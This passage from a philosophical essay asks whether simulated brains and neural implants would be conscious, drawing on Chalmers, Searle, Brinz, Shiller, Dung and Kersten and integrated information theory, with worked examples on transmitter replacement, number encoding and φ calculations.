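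A perfect simulation of a storm is not a storm, but a perfect simulation of a calculator is a calculator. So the fact that a program perfectly simulates a brain is not enough reason to affirm or deny that it is conscious. One side has assumed that consciousness is like the storm, and the other that it is like the calculator.

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a reply to Chalmers, offers an independent reason to prefer the storm comparison. He tries to explain why people are tempted to think a simulated mind is real when nobody thinks a simulated furnace is. We can see that nothing moves in a computer model of the solar system and that a computer model of a furnace leaves the house cold. But only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so a simulated mind without feeling would look to everyone else like one with feeling, and we'd easily mistake it for a real mind.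 Harnad thinks that feeling may depend on certain physical dynamics, as heating does, and that a synthetic device without neurons might have them.

This is a good account of how we could fail to notice that feeling is absent. It isn't evidence that feeling is absent, because we would also fail to notice feeling if it were present.

Kanai and Ma state the defender's position as a theorem. If consciousness depends on the causal and computational organisation that a system has in its own right, and if a simulation physically has the same organisation as a brain, then the simulation has the same consciousness. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, but an opponent can use it to see what to look for, which is a feature of the brain that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks. The defender still has to show that an ordinary computer running a brain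 simulation physically has the same organisation as the brain, a question Kanai and Ma leave open.

### Taking out the transducers

One argument starts from the implants and changes them into a program by small steps. The first chip in Chalmers's series has living neurons on every side, so it needs transducers. Once the surgeon has replaced a neighbouring neuron too, the transducers between the two chips are pointless, because the first chip would convert a number into neurotransmitter only for the second to convert it back. Chalmers has the surgeon replace these transducers with an ordinary digital connection.

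Chemical transmission disappears gradually as neurons are replaced. Suppose the surgeon has replaced a randomly chosen fraction p of the neurons. A connection can do without transmitter only if both of its ends are digital, which is true of about p² of the connections. So when half the neurons have been replaced, three quarters of the originally chemical connections still use real transmitter, and when 90% have been replaced, 19% still do. Once every neuron has been replaced, transducers remain only where the chips connect to the senses and the muscles.

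If experience needs real transmitter, the patient loses their experience during the replacement. The defender will say that the wire now has every effect on the second cell that the transmitter used to have. If some of the transmitter also drifted to other cells and influenced them, that influence was part of the organisation, and the chips have to reproduce it. The replacement could then lack only a contribution to experience that made no difference to what any cell did. The patient would lose their experience while insisting that nothing had changed, which Chalmers finds so hard to believe in the case of Joe.

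Harnad doesn't claim that this would happen, but he denies that Chalmers has ruled it out. In the story, the patient's behaviour never changes, so a patient who lost all feeling couldn't say so, and the lack of any complaint isn't evidence that nothing was lost. This seems correct, but the defender's point was that a rational, conscious person halfway through the operation would be badly wrong about their own mind, not that the patient's report proves anything. Harnad's reply doesn't make that error any easier to accept.

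At this stage there is still one chip for each original neuron, and all the chips work at once. Now the surgeon gives the work of two chips to one processor, which updates each neuron's numbers in turn and stores them separately in memory. Chalmers describes the same change using demons, small creatures that each do the work of one neuron. A single demon replaces two neighbouring demons, then more, until one demon maintains the entire pattern, perhaps as marks on slips of paper. Chalmers thinks that the experiences would continue and would belong to the whole system. The demon would not share them, since it only makes sure that each mark has the right effect on the others. If a processor replaces the demon, the result is a brain in software, connected to a body.

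This step is harder to defend than removing the transducers. Each chip used to act on the next one, but now a "neuron" is an area of memory that does nothing until the processor reads it. Mikula objects to simulated minds for this reason. He grants that a computer could reproduce all of a brain's activity and computations, but says that the causal structure of its logic gates would be vastly different from that of neurons working in parallel. He thinks a different kind of computer might have the right structure.

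A reader answered that two systems have the same causal structure if they would respond in the same way to the same changes in conditions. Suppose neuron B fired only because neuron A did. In a faithful simulation, the simulated B wouldn't have fired unless the simulated A had, and real voltages in the computer's memory and processor make this true.

The two of them mean different things by "causal structure". Chalmers's definition supports the reader's view, because causal topology ignores how the links between parts work, and a link that runs through a shared processor is still a link. But this shows only that merging the chips preserves causal topology, not that consciousness depends on causal topology rather than on parts acting directly on one another. To show the second claim, Chalmers has to run the replacement argument again, with processors being merged instead of neurons being replaced.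 The argument is that if merging dimmed the patient's experience, they would still describe it as vivid. This is a serious answer, but every objection to the original argument applies to it too. An opponent can also say that merging changes the organisation at a level that counts, so the patient isn't a functional isomorph of their earlier self in the sense that matters.

Harnad doubts that a brain could be divided into transducers (sensors and muscles) and a purely computational core. He suspects that sensing and moving are most of what the brain does, throughout the brain, though he allows that this is an empirical question. If he is right, the engineers' program would fail to behave like the person well before the end of the series. Otherwise, they could go further and simulate the body as well. Kanai and Ma would accept this, provided that the simulation includes the body and its surroundings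 if these are part of the relevant organisation under the correct theory of consciousness.

### Would the program be wrong about itself?

Mikula points out that the finished program's answer is no evidence of consciousness when it says it is conscious. The original person would have said the same, so an accurate simulation of that person is guaranteed to say it too.

A better argument starts from why people say that they are conscious. Processes in a person's brain lead them to say it, and a faithful simulation has a counterpart for each of these processes, so any functional explanation of the person's claim also explains the simulation's. If only the person is conscious, the same reasoning has led the person to a true claim and the simulation to a false one, and the person seems to be right by coincidence. One of Mikula's readers asked whether Mikula, if he discovered that he was a simulation,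 would decide that his consciousness was an illusion or that he had been wrong about simulations.

An opponent can try to explain the coincidence away. When a thermometer in a hot kitchen reads 40 degrees, the thermometer in a computer model of the kitchen can also read 40 without the computer being hot. The real thermometer still isn't right by luck, because the kitchen's heat raised its mercury. Similarly, if experience is a physical process in the brain, that process could be what makes the person say they are conscious, while the program makes the same claim because engineers built it to match, using a number to represent the process.

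This reply works only if experience affects what people say. Some opponents hold that experience depends on the brain's material but has no effect on anyone's behaviour or beliefs. They can't use the thermometer analogy, and they have no better reason to trust their own claim to be conscious than to trust the program's. Derek Shiller raises a similar problem for quantum theories of consciousness in a comment on a blog post by Parra (2025), *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*. If consciousness consists of quantum effects, and our beliefs about it are sensitive to the facts, those effects have to influence our beliefs in a very targeted way, and Shiller sees no obvious mechanism for this. Parra replied that he expects the mechanism to be far from obvious, and suggested quantum entanglement as a candidate.

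### Does it matter how fast the program runs?

Parra's post mainly argues that a software neuron connected to living cells has to respond within milliseconds. In the leaky integrate-and-fire example, a small push to a cell's voltage fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the cell needs several pushes close together to fire, and a software neuron delivers one of them 50 milliseconds late, the earlier pushes will have lost about 92% of their effect by the time it arrives. The software will then have failed to do the neuron's job, even though it calculated the right output.

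A complete simulation doesn't have this problem. If it runs a thousand times slower than a brain, one simulated second takes about 17 minutes, but all the simulated neurons slow down equally, so the pushes still arrive together. The problem returns if the program is connected to a real body, because a robot that takes 17 minutes to do what a person does in a second can't catch a ball. The program can run at any speed only if its body and surroundings are simulated too.

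Removing the transducers one by one therefore produces a program that runs as fast as a living brain. To extend the argument to a slower program, a defender also has to claim that slowing everything down equally makes no difference to experience. Chalmers concedes that his replacement arguments can't rule out differences in experience due purely to speed.

Parra thinks speed rules out an equivalent artificial neuron. The material that does a computation determines how fast it runs, and some of the brain's material is very fast. Neurons influence one another through the electric field around them (an effect called ephaptic coupling) as well as through synapses, and changes in a field spread almost instantly. An artificial neuron that reproduced all of this too slowly would be like a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian. Parra answers the objection that only relative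 timing matters inside a simulation by arguing that, past a certain level of detail, a computer would need longer than the age of the universe to simulate even some simple systems.

A field may spread almost instantly, but it affects a neuron by changing the voltage across its membrane, which takes time to respond. In the same simple model, a steady push has only about 5% of its eventual effect in the first millisecond, so a chip that registered the field a tenth of a millisecond late would add very little delay compared with the membrane's own response time. It is harder to calculate the combined field of billions of neurons every tenth of a millisecond, and Parra is right that nobody should assume this is easy. But his universe-long calculations are for a much finer level of physical detail, and he doesn't show that a neuron's work depends on that level.

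Another reader, VictorW, replied that the important question was whether silicon could sustain consciousness in principle, and that needing more silicon than the Earth contains would be a relatively minor point. Mitchell Porter shares Parra's suspicion that consciousness depends on fundamental physics, but he denied that the complexity of neurons counts against computational theories. If fields and other processes matter, he said, the simulation just has to be a little more fine-grained. Parra responded that "a little more" greatly understates the detail required. If consciousness is a physical substance, a simulation that leaves out any level of detail isn't made of that substance. That may be so, but the argument is now about what consciousness is made of and no longer about speed.

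Parra's argument weakens the use of halfway cases to connect a brain with a simulation more than it weakens the conclusion that a running simulation is as good as an implant. If physics prevented any artificial neuron from keeping up with living ones, there would be no halfway cases. Chalmers couldn't dismiss this as a practical obstacle, because his principle is about what the laws of nature allow. A defender of the conclusion would have to fall back on the argument from self-report, which needs no halfway cases and works just as well for a slow program.

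*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, notes that the usual definitions of digital computation count steps but ignore how long each step takes. It quotes Shiller's question about pausing a computation mid-experience for 1,000 years. Does the experience stretch across the gap, or does the subject feel nothing in between? A defender of simulation can say that the subject would notice no gap, because the program's memories and judgements would be the same as without the pause. This leaves open whether the subject feels anything during the pause.

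The same paper reports a proposal by O'Ritchie and Klein to treat correct timing as part of a computer's task, as it is for the computer that fires a car's airbags. This gives up medium independence, the idea that one can fully specify a computation without naming any physical material, because not every material is fast enough. The paper treats the change as enriching computational functionalism rather than rejecting it. A defender who accepted the change could still claim that a program running at the speed of a brain is conscious, but would have no grounds for claiming this of a program running a thousand times too slowly.

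## The case that the organisation must be physically built

If a program must run at the right speed to be conscious, then consciousness depends on one physical property of the machine. On the middle position it depends on more, because the voltages, connections and causes in a neuron model must exist as physical features of the hardware. People who hold this view can still be functionalists, since they care about what the parts do and don't require living cells.

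### Searle's causal powers

In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. By following the rules he is running a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. From this, Searle concluded in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding.

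One objection to Searle's Chinese room is that a program could instead copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining the man in the room opening and closing valves, in the right order, in a system of water pipes with a connection for every synapse. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they reproduce the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

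Searle thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, since duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects, and that some other chemistry might also work. The blog post *Searle on Artificial Intelligence AI* (2018) quotes another of his papers, in which he calls it a factual question whether silicon chips, vacuum tubes or even beer cans could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. So although Searle championed biological naturalism, his argument against programs doesn't rule out an implant, or even a conscious computer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* separates challenges to computational functionalism from challenges to digital consciousness itself. Searle's argument is only of the first kind, because a computer running the right program might also happen to have the right causal powers.

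It is unclear which of the brain's powers a replacement needs. A brain has the power to tip a scale, but nobody thinks a replacement needs that one. If the right powers are whichever ones produce a mind, then the demand for them is true by definition. Searle himself called it a trivial consequence of the claim that brains produce minds. The demand gives an engineer little guidance, because there is no test for whether a chip has the power to produce consciousness.

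### Models, simulations and duplicates

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz tries to make the demand more precise by considering what "the same causal powers" might mean. Having *all* of a brain's powers would require an exact copy, memories included, which is far more than understanding Chinese requires. Requiring the duplicate to belong to the same natural kind as brains is also too strict, because an artificial heart duplicates a heart without meeting that condition. Brinz therefore asks only for the powers relevant to whatever we are trying to explain. Scientists already have to separate relevant powers from irrelevant ones when they build a model.

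For Brinz, a model is a mathematical structure together with an interpretation. The interpretation states which measurable property each variable stands for and which causal process changes those properties. Without an interpretation, the equations don't describe any particular system. The equations for a planet orbiting the sun can also describe the electron in a hydrogen atom, if the variables stand for the electron's position and electrical attraction replaces gravity.

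He then defines his two main terms.

- A system **simulates** a target if its measurable properties map onto the mathematical states of a model of the target.
- A system **duplicates** a target if its measurable properties correspond one to one with the model's states and preserve their structure, if they are the properties that the model names, and if the causal processes that the model names make them change.

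His main example is a model of forest fires that Drossel and Schwabl published in 1992. Divide a forest into squares and write 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree and 2 for a burning tree. At each step, every tree next to a burning tree catches fire, every burning tree becomes empty ground, and everything else stays the same. A row of five squares might develop like this:

| Step | Squares |
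|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 2 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 2 0 2 0 |
| 2 | 2 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The fire spreads in both directions until it runs out of trees. The same numbers could represent an infection passing along a row of beds. They represent a fire only because the modeller says that 2 stands for a burning tree and that heat makes the next tree catch fire.

A laptop can run this model with two memory capacitors for each square. In Brinz's simplified version, both are empty for bare ground, only the second is charged for an unburned tree, and only the first is charged for a burning tree. The charges change in step with the model, so the laptop simulates the fire. It doesn't duplicate the fire, because no part of the laptop is burning and heat doesn't cause the charges to change.

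Suppose some students put candles on a large chessboard to stand for trees. They light one in the middle and then follow the rules by hand, lighting its neighbours and removing the burned ones. The candles really burn, so the board has the properties described in the model. But the fire spreads because the students spread it, so this is still only a simulation. If they instead use matches, set close enough together for each to light the next, they only need to light the middle one. The fire then spreads through heat, as it does in a forest, so the matches duplicate the forest fire relative to the model.

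A computer that simulates a brain is like the candles in one way, because its processor does for the simulated neurons what the students do for the flames.

People often duplicate things without modelling them first. Brinz says this is compatible with defining duplication "relative to the model", because nobody has to write the model down. A student who is just playing with the matches produces the same duplicate as a careful one, provided the model correctly describes the result. Brinz also thinks relativity to a model explains what we say about hearts. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a heart relative to a model of fluid flow. A heart printed from human cells can't do a heart's work, but it duplicates one relative to models of anatomy and the immune system. The two objects are very different, and neither is *the* duplicate until someone says which features of a heart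 they care about.

The match also doesn't have to be perfect, since no two physical systems are exactly alike and models have a margin of error. It covers only what the model is about. A forest fire in northern Germany may duplicate one in western Portugal, but Germany doesn't duplicate Portugal, because the model supports conclusions only about fires. Likewise, a chip that duplicates a neuron relative to a model of spikes has duplicated only the neuron's spiking, which may or may not be what matters for consciousness. Brinz's definitions help people who think simulated brains are unconscious to say exactly what a simulation lacks, but those people still need a separate reason to believe that consciousness requires it. Brinz himself doesn't argue that simulated brains are unconscious.

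### What a duplicate brain would need

To see what the definitions require of a brain, Brinz applies them to a model that Izhikevich and Edelman published in 2008. It has a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. Each neuron needs two equations and each synapse four, which makes just over two billion equations altogether. Izhikevich and Edelman ran the model on a cluster of 60 processors, and that was a simulation. According to Brinz, a duplicate would have to meet at least these conditions:

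1. It contains vast numbers of parts with the capacitance, voltage and current of neurons, and vast numbers with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes.
3. The movement of ions drives the activity.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change their strength over both short and long periods.
6. The parts have the right connections to one another.

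Separate devices already meet most of these conditions. One system will have up to ten million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has. The silicon neuron from 1991 produces realistic spikes, another device works by moving ions, and the half-living synapse responds to dopamine. But Brinz says no existing chip comes close to meeting all six, and he expects there to be more conditions.

These conditions are too strict for most defenders of the middle position. The third and fourth exclude every circuit that works only by moving electrons, however well it imitates a neuron. The capacitor circuit that reached threshold after 28 milliseconds is only a simulation of a cell relative to this model, but it is a duplicate relative to Lapicque's much simpler equation, if we read that equation as describing charge that builds up on an insulator and leaks away through a resistance. Whether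 an analogue implant counts as a duplicate therefore depends on which model we choose. Defenders of the middle position need a standard that includes the circuit but excludes the program.

### Duplicating the computation instead

Under Brinz's looser standard, an engineer might duplicate the brain's computations instead of its biology. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and engineers can build one using voltages or magnets. A model of a computation doesn't specify a material, so a magnetic AND gate can duplicate an electronic one.

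Brinz keeps two requirements that still exclude some programs. For each variable in the model, the hardware must have a measurable property that rises and falls in proportion to it, and the hardware's parts must interact in the arrangement the model specifies. For example, a one-tape machine doesn't duplicate a two-tape machine, even if their states correspond perfectly.

The simplest neural networks show what the demands mean in practice. In these models, each artificial neuron multiplies every input by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and applies a function to the total:

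output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

A circuit can produce this sum without calculating it. The inputs can be voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the weights can be components that conduct 3 and 4 microamps per volt. The currents are then 0.6 and 0.4 microamps, and they add up to 1 microamp where the two wires meet. If the first component conducts twice as well, the total rises to 1.6 microamps. Some experimental chips store the weights in memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them, so the weights can change with use. Brinz thinks that chips of this kind could duplicate small neural networks, and that so could a classroom machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys, in which the distance a lever moves represents a neuron's activity.

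Now take a modelled voltage that rises from 10 to 15 millivolts above rest. In the capacitor circuit, a real voltage rises by half, and so does the charge. The program stores the voltage in 32 memory cells, one for the sign, eight for a number E, and 23 for a fraction f. The stored value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f).

For both 10 and 15, E is 130, so the value is 8 × (1 + f). Since 10 is 8 × 1.25 and 15 is 8 × 1.875, f goes from 0.25 to 0.875. In binary, the first three digits of f change from 010 to 111, so two cells switch from 0 to 1 and the other 30 stay the same.

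| Modelled voltage | Charge on a 0.4-nanofarad capacitor | Bits for E | First bits of f | Cells holding a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mV | 4.0 picocoulombs | 10000010 | 010 | 3 |
| 15 mV | 6.0 picocoulombs | 10000010 | 111 | 5 |
| 16 mV | 6.4 picocoulombs | 10000011 | 000 | 3 |

If a charged memory cell holds a 1, the number of charged cells rises from three to five as the modelled voltage rises by 50%, then drops back to three when the voltage rises by one more millivolt. No charge or voltage in the memory therefore changes in proportion to the modelled voltage, and Brinz concludes that no ordinary digital simulation duplicates a neural computation.

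On this standard, the digital chip with transducers fails along with the program it runs, and the implant that passes is the analogue one.

### Is a stored number like a temperature?

Someone might object that Brinz is looking for the modelled voltage at the wrong level. A gas has a real temperature even though none of its molecules does. Similarly, the pattern across all 32 memory cells has a value of 15 even though no single cell does. Perhaps that higher-level property is what rises by half.

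Brinz agrees that higher-level properties can be real. But the order of temperatures doesn't depend on us, whereas the order of patterns in memory depends on a coding convention. A hotter gas has more energy of motion per molecule, and it has a higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. In memory, the patterns 0011 and 0100 stand for 3 and 4 when read in the usual direction, but for 12 and 2 when read from the other end. Changing the direction reverses their order without moving any charge.

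This argument is convincing for a pattern by itself, but less so for a pattern in a running machine. When the stored voltage passes the threshold, a circuit in the processor sends a physical signal, and the program registers a spike. That circuit responds to the memory cells in the same way however anyone chooses to read them. A defender of simulation can say that what the machine does with the patterns gives them their order, and that this is no more a matter of convention than a neuron's threshold.

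Brinz has another reply that doesn't depend on conventions. Even if representing a number were a measurable property, a simulation would still have the wrong causal processes. Connected neurons in a brain act on each other at their synapses, but the memory cells for two connected neurons in a computer have no more causal contact than the cells for two unconnected neurons.

This second reply is stronger, because the demand for proportional quantities would be easy to meet. A programmer could store the voltage in a row of 200 cells and charge one cell for every tenth of a millivolt. If the voltage rose from 10 to 15 millivolts, the number of charged cells would rise from 100 to 150, and the total charge would rise by half, as Brinz requires. It would be very odd if this made an unconscious program conscious, since the same processor would still be running the same steps. So if physical organisation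 matters, the way the parts act on one another probably matters most.

Brinz doubts that the simulation could contain virtual neurons that act on one another directly, partly because Kohár's *Illusionism about virtual causation* (2024) argues that causal interaction between virtual objects is an illusion.

### Separate hardware for each part

Suppose a program simulates 1,000 neurons in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A central loop fetches the first neuron's numbers, works out its new voltage, stores the result and moves on to the next. Simulating one second takes ten million updates, and on a simple machine the same circuit performs them all. In a brain, each neuron has its own membrane, which responds to its inputs whatever the rest of the brain is doing, with no central loop to update it.

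The program lacks what Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls "enbrainment". A system is enbrained to the degree that specific pieces of hardware perform the main parts of its algorithm. The same components must do the same jobs from moment to moment, without taking on many very different jobs, and must work for that one system throughout its life.

A chip built only for mining Bitcoin is a good example because each step of the calculation has its own circuit. The equipment behind a public random-number website does only one job, but it serves lotteries, game developers and researchers at once, so it doesn't belong to any one system. Ordinary computers are much less enbrained than either. The processor does whatever the next instruction requires, and the computer may move a stored number within memory while the program runs. In a data centre,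 different processors may even produce different parts of a single reply from a language model.

Human brains seem to be enbrained to a fair degree. One region specialises in recognising faces, for instance, and damage to a specialised region often causes lasting loss of the corresponding ability. But researchers have linked the cingulate cortex to emotion, attention, memory, decision-making and several other functions, and some neuroscientists doubt that functions belong to particular regions at all. Shiller replies that a function could still have its own circuit even if that circuit were spread across the brain.

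Enbrainment and Brinz's standard don't always pick out the same machines. Digital chips such as Intel's Loihi have many small processors that keep their settings in their own memory and send one another brief messages. Because moving data takes time and energy, each processor mostly keeps the same role, which makes the chip relatively enbrained. But it stores numbers as bits, so it fails Brinz's demand for proportional quantities. Conversely, an engineer could store each neuron's voltage on its own capacitor and use one shared circuit to process the capacitors in turn. The stored voltages would be proportional, but the machine would still depend on a central loop. Someone who thinks that organisation must be physically built has to decide which of these machines is the better candidate for consciousness. The digital chip is the better candidate if the way parts act on one another matters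 most.

### Why might it matter which hardware does the work?

Shiller's case for enbrainment builds on his earlier "integrity constraints", conditions that a system's parts might have to meet before its organisation could make it conscious. *Implementing artificial consciousness* (Dung and Kersten, 2024) explains them with everyday examples. The parts must have a fairly direct relation to the physical material, unlike a company's financial health, which depends on ownership, contracts and complicated laws. They must also work through their own causal powers, as a bomb does when its chemicals explode, unlike a book, which affects the world only through its readers. The parts must also last, and not just be a succession of different things that fill the same role.

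A simulated neuron does badly on all of these. It is like the book because its stored voltage has no effect until the processor reads it.

Shiller's online summary, *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, uses a hypothetical "brain transducer" to show why lasting parts might matter. The machine breaks down a frozen brain and builds a new frozen brain from different atoms, in the state the old one would have reached a moment later had it not been frozen. It then repeats the process with each new brain. The series passes through the same states as a living brain, but Shiller thinks we should take seriously the possibility that it has no unified experience, or no experience at all. A simulated neuron whose numbers keep moving to different memory cells might have a similar problem.

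In this example, however, the atoms are new each time and the frozen neurons also never fire, because an outside machine produces every change of state. If someone replaced all the atoms in a living brain every second while its neurons kept firing normally, we would be much less tempted to say that the person had lost consciousness. So the example may be persuasive more because of the machine, which plays the same part as the students with the candles, than because of the new atoms.

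Shiller also connects the constraints to a choice between two kinds of functionalism. A system-first functionalist starts with things that exist in their own right and asks whether they stand in the right relations to one another. A pattern-first functionalist looks for the right relations anywhere and uses the pattern to decide what counts as a part. Neurons exist whether or not they belong to a mind, but a variable in a running program is hard to identify except by its place in the program. A system-first functionalist may therefore doubt that a variable can play a neuron's role.

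### Dung and Kersten's dilemma

Dung and Kersten are sceptical of the integrity constraints, and of any view that the right computation is enough for consciousness but ordinary computers can't perform it. They ask whether the constraints apply to all computation or only to the computation behind consciousness.

If the constraints apply to all computation, then laptops don't compute, since they don't meet the constraints, and that is clearly wrong. If the constraints apply only to consciousness, they seem arbitrary, because someone who thinks consciousness needs only the right computation has no reason to set a higher standard for that computation than for any other. Dung and Kersten compare this to having one account of how wooden parts make up a house and another for concrete parts.

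They accept that physical details matter to whether a machine computes. On the theory they prefer, the machine's working parts must explain what it does, and each part needs enough distinguishable states for its job, as a transistor needs two stable states to hold a bit. They think these weaker requirements, which laptops easily meet, explain why the constraints seem attractive.

The dilemma works against anyone who accepts computational functionalism, but a defender of the middle position can reject that view. They can grant that the laptop computes everything a brain computes, but say that consciousness requires parts that physically act on one another in the right pattern. This is still a form of functionalism. Dung and Kersten recognise that rejecting computational functionalism avoids the dilemma. The main alternatives they discuss tie consciousness to biology, but a functionalist about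 physical organisation need not do so.

They also argue that even if consciousness needed analogue computing, digital computers could still be conscious, because a digital machine can approximate the output of a general-purpose analogue computer as closely as we like. This doesn't answer Brinz, who can accept that the outputs match because his objection is about what happens inside the machine.

Dung and Kersten's stronger objection is that the case for the constraints rests mostly on intuitions about strange imaginary machines. Those intuitions vary, and many people may change their minds when they remember that such a machine would describe its experiences in as much detail as a person does. Shiller doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. In a comment on his own summary, he says he sees no good reason to prefer functionalism that allows conscious programs to functionalism that doesn't,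 and that the project left him more confused.

Because enbrainment comes in degrees, the middle position also has to deal with Chalmers's argument about merging a patient's chips until one processor does everything. Mogensen's reply might help. A defender could say that it gradually becomes indeterminate whether the chips still form the right physical pattern, so nobody in the series ever has a faded experience. But this reply would need its own version of neural holism, and it still wouldn't explain why the number of processors should matter to experience when it makes no difference to what the patient says or does.

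### Lift or combustion?

If consciousness needs a physical process, simulating that process won't produce it, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce rain. The process might also require particular materials. In the online discussion of *Against functionalism*, a dialogue in which a writer argues with himself about replacing neurons, one reader notes that a steel wing produces lift as a bird's wing does, but steel doesn't burn as wood does because it lacks the right chemical energy. The reader calls the view that consciousness is like lift "physical functionalism". On this view, consciousness needs a suitable physical process, but many materials can support it.

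With lift, we can check this. The standard formula is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends mainly on its shape and angle. For air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 10 metres per second, an area of 0.1 square metres and a C of 1, the lift is 6 newtons, enough to hold up about 600 grams. The formula contains nothing about what the wing is made of, so a steel wing of the same shape gets the same 6 newtons. It does contain the density of the air, and that is why a wing in a vacuum, or in a computer, gets no lift. The theory of combustion, on the other hand, does mention the chemistry of the fuel.

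Researchers have no widely accepted formula like this for consciousness. If the right one mentioned only voltages and the way parts affect one another, analogue silicon would be a suitable material, but if it mentioned ions or metabolism, a silicon brain would not be conscious, however closely its structure matched a biological one.

Another participant in the discussion doubts that the middle position is stable. Once we admit that some physical differences matter, each further difference between neurons and their replacements is another reason to say that the function isn't quite the same, until only the original physical system will do. The physical functionalist replies that consciousness is too robust to depend on every physical detail. It survives noise, changes of temperature and the constant rewiring of the brain. It also survives when alcohol, caffeine or fever alters the chemistry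 of neurons all over the brain, and surgeons can remove large areas without abolishing it. Octopuses and birds probably have it too, although their nervous systems are laid out very differently from ours.

This is good evidence that consciousness doesn't depend on the exact state of every molecule. It is much weaker evidence that consciousness is like lift, because fires are robust too. A fire can survive gusts of wind and the loss of half its logs, and it can burn oak, pine or paper, but it still needs fuel and oxygen. Similarly, feverish, drunk and octopus brains all consist of living cells that move ions across membranes, so these examples don't show whether consciousness can exist without those physical processes.

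Defenders of the middle position therefore face two objections. Chalmers can ask why a physical voltage matters if a stored number has all the same effects on the rest of the system, and a biologist can ask why the ions that produce voltages in a brain don't matter if the voltages do. To answer both, defenders need a theory that requires certain physical causes but no particular material. Integrated information theory is meant to be such a theory.

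## What integrated information theory says of chips and simulations

Integrated information theory (IIT) sets a physical condition for consciousness without specifying a material. Its supporters can calculate whether very small networks meet this condition. They have done so for a four-part network and for a computer that simulates it, and only the network meets the condition as a whole. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published the theory in 2004, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) describes its latest major version.

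### Cause-effect power and integration

IIT starts from features that its supporters believe every experience has. For example, an experience is a single whole, since nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half. It is also definite, because it contains some things and leaves out others. Albantakis and colleagues match each feature with a requirement for the physical parts that support the experience.

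The requirements all concern cause-effect power, which is the ability to be affected and to have effects. To measure it, an experimenter would put the parts into every possible state and record how likely each next state was. Only the effects that a system has on itself count, so the signals a brain sends to the muscles add nothing to its consciousness.

To find out whether a system is a single whole, a theorist imagines replacing the signals on some of the connections between its parts with random noise, then calculates how much less the system's present state determines its past and future. The system's integrated information, written φ, is the loss from the cut that causes the smallest loss after adjusting for the number of possible connections it crosses. If some cut causes no loss, φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts.

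### A loop and a chain

Take two units, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. In a loop, each unit copies the other's last value and gets it right 90% of the time. If both are now 1, the chance that both will be 1 at the next step is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Now cut the link from A to B and feed B random values. B will be 1 only half the time, so the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. IIT 4.0 scores the loss as

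φ = p log₂(p/q),

where p is the probability before the cut and q the probability after it. For the loop, this gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.45), or about 0.69. Cutting the link from B to A gives the same result, and so does the matching calculation for the loop's past.

In a chain, A still influences B, but B doesn't influence A. Suppose A is 1 half the time, by chance. The probability that both units will be 1 is then 0.45, and cutting the link from A to B lowers it to 0.25. But the theorist also has to try a cut in the other direction. No signal passes from B to A, so this cut leaves the probability unchanged. The ratio of the probabilities with and without the cut is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0.

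| | Loop | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both units are 1 next | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| After cutting A to B | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After cutting B to A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| φ from the least damaging cut | 0.69 | 0 |

The same reasoning applies to a one-way network of any size. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* to explain why people don't seem to need the cerebellum for consciousness, although it has more neurons than the cortex. The cerebellum's circuits mostly run one way, in modules that interact little with one another.

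A recent revision of the theory lowers the loop's score. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a perfectly predictable system has no alternatives and so can't make a difference to itself. They therefore cap φ at −log₂ p. The cap is about 0.30 for the loop and zero for a loop that never makes a copying error.

### Only the highest score counts

Parts of a system can have their own φ, and so can larger systems that contain it. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the set of units with the highest φ among overlapping sets is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three connected units, a, B and C. Unit a alone has a φ of 0.06, a and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair is therefore the conscious system, or "complex", and C is outside it even though C interacts with both.

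Once theorists have found a complex, they calculate another quantity, Φ, which measures how much consciousness it has. They work out which causes and effects each subset of its units has as a whole, and note where these overlap. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in the resulting structure, and the structure's shape is supposed to determine what the experience is like. A replacement part could therefore change a patient's experience without reducing Φ.

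IIT's conclusion about implants depends heavily on the exclusion rule, which is less secure than the idea that experience is unified. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call the rule a reasonable assumption but say that introspection doesn't make it obvious.

### The network and the computer

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a network of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, and to a basic computer that simulates it. The computer stores the simulated value of each unit in a data register and the rules for the network's next state as a program. A selector circuit uses both to find the next state. A buffer holds this state until a clock lets the data registers update. The computer goes through the same sequence of states as the network for as long as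 both run, but more slowly.

| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the network | 1 | 8 |
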